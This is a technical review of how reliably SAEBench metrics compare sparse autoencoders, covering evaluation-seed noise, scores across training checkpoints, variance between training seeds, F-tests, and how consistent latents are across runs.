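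The formula also assumes that s is calculated from the new scores, pooled across both SAEs. If s comes from Chanin's table instead, it is based on five scores no matter how many new ones are collected, so t stays at 2.776. With five evaluation seeds, the threshold is then about 1.8s.

Averaging still helps a lot. On TPP top-50, the 65k Gemma Scope SAE averages 0.094 and the 16k one 0.138. This 0.044 gap is about half the single-score threshold, so one scoring of each could not have established it. With five scorings of each, the pooled standard deviation is 0.023 and the threshold falls to 0.034, which the gap exceeds. On sae-probes at k = 5, the same two SAEs differ by 0.006, which is also too small to establish with single scores but clear after five.

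### Noise on the other three SAEs

Chanin derived his thresholds from one SAE and suggests using them as a rule of thumb for others, since he says that the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two across the four he tested. His own tables show much larger differences:

| Standard deviation | Gemma 65k | Gemma 16k | gpt2-small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
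| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The factor of two holds for autointerp and for SCR top-10, his example. On SCR top-500, the noise is more than eight times higher for gpt2-small than for Llama, and gpt2-small's CV reaches 27%. On TPP top-50, both Gemma SAEs are several times noisier than the other two. For comparing Llama SAEs on TPP top-50, the Llama figures give a threshold of about 0.012, while the main table gives 0.083. Someone who used the main table's threshold could reject a real improvement.

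Some of the variation in the table comes from estimating each standard deviation from only five scores. Chanin calculates that the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. For SCR top-500 on the 65k SAE, the range is 0.013 to 0.063, which includes the gpt2-small figure. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap between gpt2-small and Llama is too wide to be explained by the small number of scores.

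SCR top-500 scores may not be normally distributed across seeds. One bad run can account for most of the standard deviation of five scores, and the tables report only means and standard deviations. For example, four scores of 0.249 and one of 0.115 would reproduce gpt2-small's mean of 0.222 and standard deviation of 0.060. This is plausible because the SAE's average on SCR top-100 is 0.250. If so, SCR top-500 usually gives steady scores but occasionally fails badly, and a threshold based on the t-distribution suits that pattern poorly. Publishing the five individual scores would show whether this happened.

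### Autointerp with the same latents each time

When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents for every evaluation seed, autointerp's standard deviation on the 65k SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, the choice of latents seems to account for about three quarters of the variance on that SAE. The standard deviation fell less on the Llama SAE (from 0.004 to 0.003) and the gpt2-small SAE (from 0.003 to 0.002), and stayed at 0.003 on the 16k Gemma SAE. The true share is very uncertain because the figures are rounded and each comes from five runs.

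Fixing the latents also does not make the score more accurate. If the chosen 1,000 are unusually easy to describe, every rescoring will be too high by the same amount, and the standard deviation will not reflect that error. On the 16k SAE, the average score was 0.829 with fixed latents and 0.820 with random ones. That gap is three times the standard deviation with random latents, which is large for a difference caused only by which latents were chosen, so the two versions may also differ in some other way.

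An average can be stable even when the scores for individual latents vary a lot. If the noise in each latent's score is independent, a standard deviation of 0.002 for an average over 1,000 latents implies a standard deviation of about 0.002 × √1000 ≈ 0.06 for each latent, which is close to the effect of one wrong answer among the 14 texts the judge sees.

More direct evidence comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored a few hundred latents in SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. One of their metrics, detection, works much like SAEBench's autointerp. When they redrew the texts on which each latent fires, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

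ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that every latent keeps the same score across draws, and the team counts anything below 0.5 as poor. Detection had an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who uses autointerp to pick individual latents for study should therefore score them on several draws.

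Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that comparisons between architectures are unreliable, because choices in the procedure account for more variance than the architecture does. Their data support this conclusion less directly, since most of that variance is in the scores of single latents and shrinks when a benchmark averages over 1,000 of them. Their result for the choice of text is stronger evidence. The mean detection score on Pythia ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections, and this spread of 0.033 is about twice Chanin's threshold for autointerp. Chanin's test could not detect this variation because a new evaluation seed draws different texts from the same collection. Two papers that use different collections could therefore disagree even if each reports very little noise.

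Low noise is also not evidence that a metric is valid, since a judge that answered "none" to every autointerp question would have no reseed noise.

### Giving both SAEs the same evaluation seeds

The derivation assumes that the two scores are independent, but a researcher can choose to score both SAEs with the same evaluation seed. If that seed produces an unusually hard set of test texts, both scores will probably fall, and the difference between them will change less than either score. With a correlation of ρ between the two SAEs' scores, the variance of the difference becomes

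Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.5 the standard deviation of the difference falls by about 29%, and at ρ = 0.9 by about 68%.

To take advantage of this, the researcher would score both SAEs on the same S evaluation seeds, compute the difference in scores for each seed, and test whether the average difference is far enough from zero. This test has S − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with 2S − 2 for separate evaluation seeds, so the critical value t is larger. Sharing seeds therefore lowers the threshold only if ρ is above about 0.31 with five evaluation seeds, or about 0.58 with three.

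Chanin already has the data to estimate ρ. He used the same five evaluation seeds (42, 123, 456, 789 and 2024) for all four SAEs, and two of those SAEs read the same layer of the same model. But he reports no correlations and derives his thresholds as if the scores were independent.

The benefit of sharing an evaluation seed probably depends on the metric. In sparse probing, a shared seed can give both SAEs the same texts. In SCR and TPP, it can also give them the same classifiers, which do not depend on the SAE. The benefit should be smaller for autointerp, because it would still test unrelated latents in the two SAEs.

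One shared evaluation seed is not enough to compare two SAEs, because a set of texts can suit one SAE better than the other. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing two kinds of agent in small grid worlds. It tests both kinds on the same maps, so a map that is hard for all agents affects both scores equally. Subtracting one score from the other does not remove the effect of particular maps being easier for particular agents, so the paper estimates that effect separately. Measuring the equivalent effect for SAEs would require repeating the comparison on several sets of texts.

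Karvonen and colleagues recommend another form of repetition, comparing architectures at several sparsity levels to check that a reported gain is more than "statistical noise". Their own SAEs target six values of L0. If two architectures were equally good and the noise at each level were independent, one of them would score higher at all six only about 3% of the time. But if all six comparisons use the same evaluation seed, they also use the same texts, and a chance selection of texts could favour the same architecture at every level. Using a different evaluation seed at each sparsity level, and the same one for both architectures within a level, would avoid this, but the evaluation would have to compute the language model's activations again for each new set of texts.

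## Scoring checkpoints along a training run

Chanin tested whether metrics respond to SAE quality by running SAEBench on checkpoints, which are copies of an SAE saved during training. Rescoring a finished SAE cannot show whether they do.

Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE at each of k = 50 and k = 100. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. He saved 28 checkpoints of each: one before training, three in the first 50 million tokens, then one every 50 million tokens up to 1 billion and one every 100 million after that. Each run took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics card, and he trained each SAE with only one seed.

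He calls these four SAEs the cross-architecture panel and deliberately made them very different. A metric that cannot distinguish them is unlikely to distinguish the small variations that researchers usually compare. For each metric, he plotted one curve per SAE and checked whether the curves rose and whether they stayed apart.

### Which scores rise

Most scores do rise. Reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentangle improve through training for all four SAEs, while RAVEL's cause and isolation scores hardly move. For SCR and TPP, the direction depends on how many latents the evaluation deletes. Chanin fitted a straight line to each curve, leaving out the first 100 million tokens. These are some of the slopes, in score per billion tokens:

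| Metric and SAE | Top-10 | Top-20 | Top-50 | Top-100 | Top-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK k = 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| TPP, BatchTopK k = 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| TPP, Matryoshka k = 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| TPP, Matryoshka k = 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |
| SCR, BatchTopK k = 50 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
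| SCR, BatchTopK k = 100 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.103 | −0.060 |
| SCR, Matryoshka k = 50 | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.046 | −0.066 |

TPP rises for all four SAEs at top-10 and falls for all four from top-50 upwards. SCR falls for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting. For the Matryoshka SAEs, SCR falls only from top-50 upwards, apart from a very small decline at top-2 for k = 50.

Chanin gives no standard errors for these slopes, but they can be roughly estimated from the reseed noise. Given his checkpoint spacing, the standard error of a slope is about half the standard deviation of a single score. If each checkpoint is as noisy as a rescoring of the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, the standard error is about 0.004 for SCR top-10 and 0.005 for TPP top-10. Both BatchTopK declines on SCR top-10 are therefore far too large to be noise. For k = 50, the fitted line drops by about 0.09 over 1.4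 billion tokens, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference. The Matryoshka slope of +0.005 could easily be zero, and the smallest TPP rise, +0.010, is borderline.

Some of the paper's summaries are broader than these results support. Chanin writes in the introduction that SCR and TPP fail at canonical settings, in TPP's case because its scores get worse with more training. But his canonical setting is top-10, where TPP improves for every SAE in the panel. The discussion section more accurately limits the decline to top-50 and above. For SCR, the main text reports declines on two of the four SAEs at top-10, while the summary table for practitioners lists declines on "3/4 variants" without giving a top-N. The slopes support declines on two SAEs at top-10 and on all four at top-50 and above.

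The slopes of the top-500 curves show that an SAE with 100 million tokens of training tends to outscore the same SAE with 1.5 billion, which counts against the metric. Chanin also writes that the curves imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes can't support this stronger claim, because they start at 100 million tokens and he left the untrained checkpoint out of the analysis.

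How much weight the declines deserve depends on the choice of top-N. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues focus on top-20 because a person could inspect that many latents by hand. They found that the patterns they report up to top-50 break down at top-500, which they consider too many latents for human analysis. The top-500 declines highlighted in Chanin's main figure therefore concern a setting that Karvonen and colleagues had already discounted. At top-20, TPP barely changes, but SCR still falls steeply for both BatchTopK SAEs.

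### How well the scores separate the four SAEs

To measure how far apart the curves stay, Chanin uses a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = standard deviation of the SAEs' mean scores / standard deviation of the checkpoint jitter

For the numerator, he averages each SAE's scores after the first 100 million tokens and takes the standard deviation of the four averages. For the denominator, he fits a quadratic curve to each SAE's scores and measures how far the checkpoint scores lie from the curve. Fitting the curve removes any smooth rise or fall, so steady progress does not count as noise.

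Suppose four SAEs have average scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, a standard deviation of about 0.026. If jitter typically puts checkpoints 0.010 from their fitted curves, the SNR is 0.026 / 0.010 = 2.6. Assuming the jitter is normally distributed, someone who compared the two best SAEs at one checkpoint each would put them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. With jitter of 0.026, the SNR would be 1 and the error rate about 29%.

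| Metric | SNR |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 to 10 | 2.8–4.2 |
| SCR, top-2 to top-20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, top-50 and top-100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| SCR, top-50 and above | 1.5 |
| TPP, top-5, top-10 and top-500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.7 |

Chanin considers an SNR of 2 or more comfortable and says that below this, picking a winner from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip. That seems too pessimistic for autointerp. In the example above, at an SNR of 1.8, the two best SAEs would be in the wrong order about 16% of the time, and the best and worst almost never. The coin-flip description fits RAVEL's cause and isolation scores better.

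Low reseed noise evidently does not guarantee that a metric separates SAEs well. RAVEL disentangle was among the steadiest metrics when Chanin rescored one SAE, but it separates the four SAEs here much less well than sae-probes does. TPP scores at top-10 rise with training but hardly separate the SAEs, while those at top-50 and top-100 separate them fairly well but fall with training. SCR top-10 separates the SAEs better than autointerp does, so the case against it has to rest on which way its scores move with training and on whether it ranks the SAEs correctly.

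A metric with a high SNR can still rank SAEs incorrectly. For example, a metric that only measured L0 would give scores near 50, 50, 100 and 100 with almost no jitter, so its SNR would be very high. This concern is realistic because Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench scores correlate strongly with sparsity. A panel with the same L0 throughout would have removed this possibility, but it would have had less of the variety that Chanin wanted.

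The single training seed is another problem. An SAE that got a favourable start could stay ahead at all 28 checkpoints, and the SNR would include its luck as signal. More checkpoints from the same run would not fix this. Chanin retrained SAEs from new seeds only for a second panel of more similar Matryoshka SAEs, where TPP and SCR again fell at large top-N.

The jitter is also hard to interpret as a measure of noise. Chanin calls it a lower bound on the metric's noise because it includes some real change in the SAE between checkpoints. But real change would add to the jitter and make it an upper bound. The jitter may still underestimate the noise for a better reason, which is that he mostly kept SAEBench's default settings, so every checkpoint was probably scored on the same texts. If so, the jitter leaves out the noise that comes from drawing new texts.

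### Is the more trained SAE the better one?

Training time is a reasonable proxy for quality early in a run but less clearly so later. Karvonen and colleagues scored checkpoints of TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, from untrained to 500 million tokens. Many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved only slowly afterwards, though they caution that small numerical gains could still matter in practice. Chanin's slopes start at 100 million tokens, when the remaining improvement may be small enough for a slow side effect of training to outweigh it.

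Mean squared error keeps improving and has the highest SNR, but it is a poor standard of quality because it is what training minimises. It can improve even while absorption moves the latents away from the model's real concepts. It also favours a larger k, because an SAE that can use 100 latents per input has more to reconstruct with than one limited to 50.

Mean squared error is also steady partly because of its sample size. SAEBench averages its reconstruction scores over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the error at each token is a continuous number, whereas SCR relies on yes-or-no answers for several thousand texts. Chanin uses the high SNR of mean squared error to argue that other metrics have room to improve, but a metric based on labelled concepts may never come close to that SNR.

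Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a separate test of whether more training data helps. They trained separate SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, where Chanin took checkpoints from a single run. These are some of their SCR top-20 scores on Gemma-2-2B, for randomly selected data:

| SAE | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
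| BatchTopK, 16k latents, k = 160 | 0.345 | 0.308 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| BatchTopK, 65k latents, k = 160 | 0.337 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.202 |
| JumpReLU, 65k latents, L0 ≈ 80 | 0.369 | 0.328 | 0.308 | 0.255 |
| Matryoshka, 16k latents, k = 160 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.459 | 0.442 |
| Matryoshka, 65k latents, k = 160 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

The pattern resembles Chanin's. SCR falls with more data for the wide BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs but stays steady or rises for the Matryoshka ones. The drop from 0.337 to 0.202 is more than four times the minimum reliable difference for SCR top-20, so evaluation noise cannot explain it. Since the narrow BatchTopK SAE shows no clear decline, width seems to matter as well as training.

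TPP top-20 also fell for the wide BatchTopK SAE with k = 80, from 0.052 to 0.019. Ghosh and colleagues describe TPP as remarkably insensitive to the amount of data, but they base this on a narrow BatchTopK SAE and a wide ReLU one.

The cause of these changes is somewhat unclear because their description of the training is inconsistent. They write that they used each selected activation once and kept the number of optimisation steps fixed. These cannot both be true, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations provide only about 2,400 steps, while 500 million provide about 244,000. The SAEs with less data may therefore also have been trained for far fewer steps. If so, the experiment is closer to Chanin's but is weaker evidence about the effect of data alone.

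Their absorption scores suggest that some SAEs do get worse in one respect. For the wide BatchTopK SAE with k = 80, the score (where 1 means no absorption) fell from 0.899 after 5 million training tokens to 0.750 after 500 million. A metric that fell along with it could reflect a real fault. But absorption cannot be the whole explanation, because at k = 160 the absorption score improved slightly, from 0.905 to 0.923, while SCR fell by 40%.

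### Could the concept be spreading over more latents?

SCR and TPP scores could fall during training if a concept spreads over more latents, because both metrics delete a fixed number of them. Suppose an SAE represents gender with 10 broad latents early in training and 40 narrower ones later, such as latents for pronouns, first names and family roles. If the latents contribute equally at each stage, deleting 10 removes all of the gender information from the early SAE but only a quarter from the later one. The score drops even though each of the later latents may be easier to understand.

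Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this kind of feature splitting explains why SCR falls for most architectures as SAEs get wider. They also considered a simpler explanation, that deleting 20 latents from a larger dictionary removes a smaller share of it. They compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every top-N from 5 to 500, and report that architectures without a hierarchy still did worse when wider. However, the figure's caption lists ReLU SAEs, which have no hierarchy, among those that improve.

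If splitting is responsible, the slopes should show the score dropping at small top-N and recovering at large top-N, because deleting 50 latents in the example would remove gender completely from both SAEs. The two Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin rescored roughly follow this pattern. The 16k SAE scores far higher than the 65k SAE on SCR top-10, but by top-100 the 65k SAE has caught up, scoring 0.364 against 0.347.

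Training affects the scores differently. SCR falls for the BatchTopK SAEs at every top-N, and for k = 100 it falls fastest at top-100. TPP rises at small top-N and falls at large top-N, the reverse of what splitting predicts. Splitting might still explain this in a more complicated way. Training may produce a few latents that match "accountant" more closely, which would raise TPP at top-10, and spread the rest of the information over thousands of latents for related words, which would lower TPP at top-500. Chanin's slopes cannot confirm this, because TPP also falls if deleting the latents does more damage to the other classes' probes. Reporting the damage to the intended probe separately from the damage to the others would show which happened.

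A more direct test would record how many latents an evaluation has to delete at each checkpoint to reach a fixed score, such as closing 20% of the SCR gap. Chanin could estimate this number by interpolating between the scores he already has at seven values of top-N. If the number grew during training but the best score across top-N values stayed the same, the concept would have spread across more latents without becoming harder to isolate.

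Whether spreading is a problem depends on what the SAE is for. It is a disadvantage for someone who wants to remove gender from a classifier by inspecting 10 latents, but it may not matter to someone who wants a list of the features a model uses, since the model may well represent gender through many specific features. SCR at a fixed top-N measures usefulness for the first task, so a decline does not necessarily mean the metric is wrong.

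### Checking against known features

To tell whether a metric is faulty or an SAE is getting worse, we need a measure of quality that does not depend on training time. Ghosh and colleagues partly provide one by matching each SAE's latents to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. The latents were clearly still changing after many of the benchmark scores had levelled off. But the reference is just another SAE, so becoming more like it is an improvement only if its latents are correct.

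Synthetic data would provide a better reference because its correct features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on such data but scored them only after training, so his audit has no feature-recovery curve to compare with the SCR and TPP curves. Among the finished SAEs, SCR at large top-N tends to be lower when recovery is better, which makes a fault in the metric more likely. Those SAEs differ in architecture and L0 rather than in training time, so this result does not show whether the same pattern holds within a run.

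Saving checkpoints of the synthetic SAEs would fill this gap, and each SAE takes only 20 to 30 minutes to train. If recovery of the planted features rose while SCR fell, SCR would not be tracking quality. If recovery fell too, the SAE would be getting worse, and the requirement that scores rise with training would be wrong for that part of the run.

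## Retraining from new seeds to separate real differences from luck

An SAE starts training from random weights, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds end up with different latents and therefore different scores. Chanin trained each SAE in his cross-architecture panel only once, so a higher score in that panel could come from a better design or a lucky seed. For a second panel, he trained every design three times.

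### The Matryoshka panel

This panel has four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which differ only in a hyperparameter n, set to 1, 2, 3 or 4. A standard Matryoshka SAE has a fixed list of inner dictionaries. These variants instead draw n inner widths at random at each training step, between 64 and 32,768 latents. The SAE is trained to reconstruct its input from the first k latents, for each drawn width k, and from the full dictionary. The draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a width between 64 and 128 is as likely as one between 16,384 and 32,768.

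Chanin deliberately kept the differences between variants small, because researchers usually compare variants of one architecture. He trained each variant with three seeds, for 300 million tokens per run, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as before with k = 100. The 12 runs took about three hours each. He saved a checkpoint every 30 million tokens and used the nine from 60 million onwards in each run, which gives 108 scores per metric.

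Nobody knows whether any of the four variants is better than the rest. All four train on the same range of widths, and a larger n mainly covers that range more evenly at each step, but it slows training. The loss adds up one reconstruction error per width, so the full dictionary supplies half of the terms at n = 1 and a fifth at n = 4. This probably explains why reconstruction gets steadily worse from n = 1 to n = 4. If a metric cannot separate these SAEs, it may be too noisy, or the SAEs may be about equally good.

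### Splitting the variance of a score

Chanin divides the variance of each metric's scores into three parts:

- V_variant is the variance of the variants' mean scores.
- V_seed is the variance between training seeds of the same variant, averaged over the variants.
- V_checkpoint is the variance between checkpoints of the same run, averaged over the runs.

The variant share is then

share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

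Here is a small invented example with two variants, two training seeds and two checkpoints:

| Run | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, training seed 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| A, training seed 1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| B, training seed 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| B, training seed 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. A averages 0.74 and B averages 0.78, so V_variant is 0.04² / 2 = 0.0008. The two runs of each variant differ by 0.06, so V_seed is 0.0018. Checkpoints differ by 0.02, so V_checkpoint is 0.0002. The variant accounts for 29% of the total, the training seed for 64% and the checkpoint for 7%. B would look far better than A to someone who used only training seed 0, but slightly worse to someone who used only training seed 1.

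Chanin treats a variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric can tell the variants apart. In the real panel, 7 of the 34 scores he examined exceed that threshold: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between input and reconstruction, the fraction of latents that are alive, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. The first three measure nearly the same thing, so the count makes the suite look somewhat better than it is. No SCR, TPP or ordinary sparse probing score reaches 0.20.

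### The simulated null and an F-test

The threshold of 0.20 comes from a simulation. Chanin replaced the 108 scores with independent random numbers, computed the variant share, and repeated this 5,000 times. The share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

This null assumes that the noise in each checkpoint is independent, but a lucky initialisation can raise the scores of all nine checkpoints in a run. If all the noise came from the training seed, each variant's mean would average three independent numbers instead of 27, and V_variant would be about a third of V_seed even if the variants were equally good. The variant share would then be near (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25, and it would exceed 0.20 in about 55% of trials.

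Real metrics lie between these extremes. If noise were independent across checkpoints, the training-seed share would be about 0.10, because averaging nine checkpoints divides the variance by nine. The share is 0.08 for sae-probes at k = 1, so Chanin's null is reasonable for that metric. It is at least 0.40 for SCR at every top-N, and 0.71 for sparse probing at k = 1.

A nested F-test avoids the problem by comparing the variants with the variation between training seeds. If the variants are equally good, the variance of means over three training seeds should be a third of the variance between single runs. Multiplying by three gives a ratio that should be close to 1:

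F = 3 × V_variant / V_seed

With four variants and three training seeds each, F has 3 and 8 degrees of freedom and exceeds 4.07 by chance only 5% of the time. The invented example has two training seeds, and its ratio is 2 × 0.0008 / 0.0018 = 0.89, so its variant share of 29% is no evidence of a difference.

The F values below were calculated for this report from Chanin's rounded shares and do not appear in his paper. The last column gives his measure of how consistently a metric ranks the four variants across training seeds, where +1 is perfect agreement.

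| Metric | Variant share | Training-seed share | Checkpoint share | F | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | over 200 | +1.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10.1 | +0.67 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8.3 | +0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 | +0.20 |
| TPP top-2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 6.4 | +0.73 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.4 | +0.67 |
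| SCR top-20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.7 | −0.33 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 2.3 | −0.20 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | about 15 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 | −0.33 |

Both sae-probes scores pass comfortably, but RAVEL disentangle does not. Its F is 2.9, and variants with no real difference would produce an F at least that high about 10% of the time. Its rank agreement is also low, at +0.20, so Chanin's claim that RAVEL disentangle carries a real signal on this panel looks too strong.

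The F-test could be too strict because Chanin used the same three training seeds for every variant. If one seed happened to suit all four variants, it would increase V_seed without making the comparison between them less reliable. But this shared effect would also leave the variants in the same order within each seed, and their order on RAVEL disentangle changes between seeds.

The variant share can also be too low, because V_checkpoint includes the steady change in a score during training. This change is why V_checkpoint dominates for mean squared error. TPP top-500 has a variant share of 0.05, which Chanin counts as no detectable signal, yet it ranks the variants almost identically under every training seed. That consistency does not make it a valid measure of quality, since the score falls during training and the top-ranked variant is the one whose score has fallen least.

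Ten of the 34 scores pass the F-test. About two would pass by luck if no metric could separate the variants, so the borderline result for autointerp is weak evidence. The values for autointerp and TPP top-500 are also sensitive to rounding in the published shares.

These shares also suggest when a researcher should add training runs and when to add checkpoints. For sparse probing at k = 1 and most SCR scores, the training seed contributes so much of the variance that extra checkpoints barely help, and the researcher needs more training runs. For sae-probes at k = 1, jitter between checkpoints could account for up to 0.65 / 9 ≈ 0.07 of the 0.08 training-seed share, so averaging more checkpoints of the same run might be enough.

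Training-seed luck also affects practical uses of sparse dictionaries. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested 15 dictionaries on a model that estimates properties of galaxies. A misplaced image mask damages the model's brightness estimate, and the task was to undo that damage by adding a dictionary direction to the model's activations. The dictionaries repaired between 26% and 75% of the damage, and changing only the training seed moved this figure by up to 18 percentage points. That is more than the gap between the dictionaries and simple linear methods, so either could have come out ahead in a test with one training seed.

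### Which variant wins

For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR top-10, TPP top-10 and sparse probing at k = 1, each training seed produces a different winner. Chanin warns that a researcher who runs such a benchmark once will report a winner that essentially depends on the training seed.

The count of nine is lower than we would expect from chance. If the winner for each training seed were random among the four variants, the chance of three different winners would be 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5%, or about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin acknowledges that chance can explain the count and uses it only as an illustration.

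Scores that always have the same winner are more informative, because chance would produce only about two. Nine scores do, but most of them measure reconstruction or how well it preserves the language model's predictions. Of the other 28 scores, only three or four have a consistent winner (a list and a table in the appendix disagree about one of them), compared with about two by chance.

The consistent winners also differ between metrics. Mean squared error favours n = 1 under every training seed, while sae-probes at k = 5 favours n = 2. More training runs would make each preference more certain, but they could not show which one reflects quality.

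### Agreement between metrics

Chanin also checks whether different metrics rank the same SAEs in the same order. He uses Spearman's rank correlation, which for four SAEs is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

where d is the difference between an SAE's ranks on the two metrics. Identical orders give +1 and reversed orders give −1. If two metrics differ only in which SAE they put first and which second, Σd² is 2 and ρ is +0.8.

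He averages ρ over all pairs of metrics whose signal-to-noise ratio is at least 1. The average is +0.44 across 30 metrics on the cross-architecture panel, but +0.08 across 17 metrics on the Matryoshka panel. He concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different.

The drop fits the rest of his results, but it has several possible causes. The Matryoshka average uses only training seed 0, so it includes luck that averaging over all three training seeds could have reduced. If Chanin ranked the variants by their means over three training seeds and the agreement rose, that would suggest the metrics share a signal that noise had hidden. If the agreement stayed near zero, the metrics might measure different properties, or the variants might be equally good.

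With only four SAEs, a single contradiction between metrics is weak evidence. Chanin highlights a correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10. Nine of the 24 possible orders of four SAEs give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much 37.5% of the time.

The +0.44 is not clear evidence of a shared measure of quality either. The cross-architecture panel contains two SAEs with k = 50 and two with k = 100, and many SAEBench scores depend on sparsity, so the metrics could agree because they all vary with k. Several of the 30 scores are also the same metric at different settings, which would tend to raise the average.

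### Matching the latents of two training runs

Sparse probing at k = 1 uses a single latent for each task. If one training run produces a clean latent for nurses and another splits that concept among several latents, the scores will differ. This could explain the large training-seed share if retrained SAEs often learn different latents.

They do, according to Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the initial weights differed. Latents have no fixed order, so the comparison first has to pair them up:

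1. Compute the cosine similarity between every latent direction in one SAE and every direction in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.
3. Do this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

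Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The cutoff of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, but the similarities mostly fell into a high group and a low group, so the results do not depend only on the choice of cutoff.

Training SAEs from more seeds kept producing new latents. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between seeds was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a larger k, and higher after longer training.

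Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the latents and scored the descriptions. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, which apparently fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose picked their examples for high scores, and van der Ben's team found that such scores for single latents change a lot when the texts change. Still, any one SAE probably misses some interpretable features that another would find.

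Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report feature consistency as a standard measure, and propose the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC = average of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over the matched pairs

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder directions from two training runs, paired by the Hungarian algorithm. TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Song's team tried several settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. These figures therefore reflect what careful tuning can achieve, and we can't infer from them how consistent an SAE chosen for other reasons would be.

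The two results are compatible. The average similarity can be 0.80 even when fewer than 80% of the latents match. For example, if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other 40% had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the 0.7 cutoff. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match, used wider SAEs and worked on a different part of the model.

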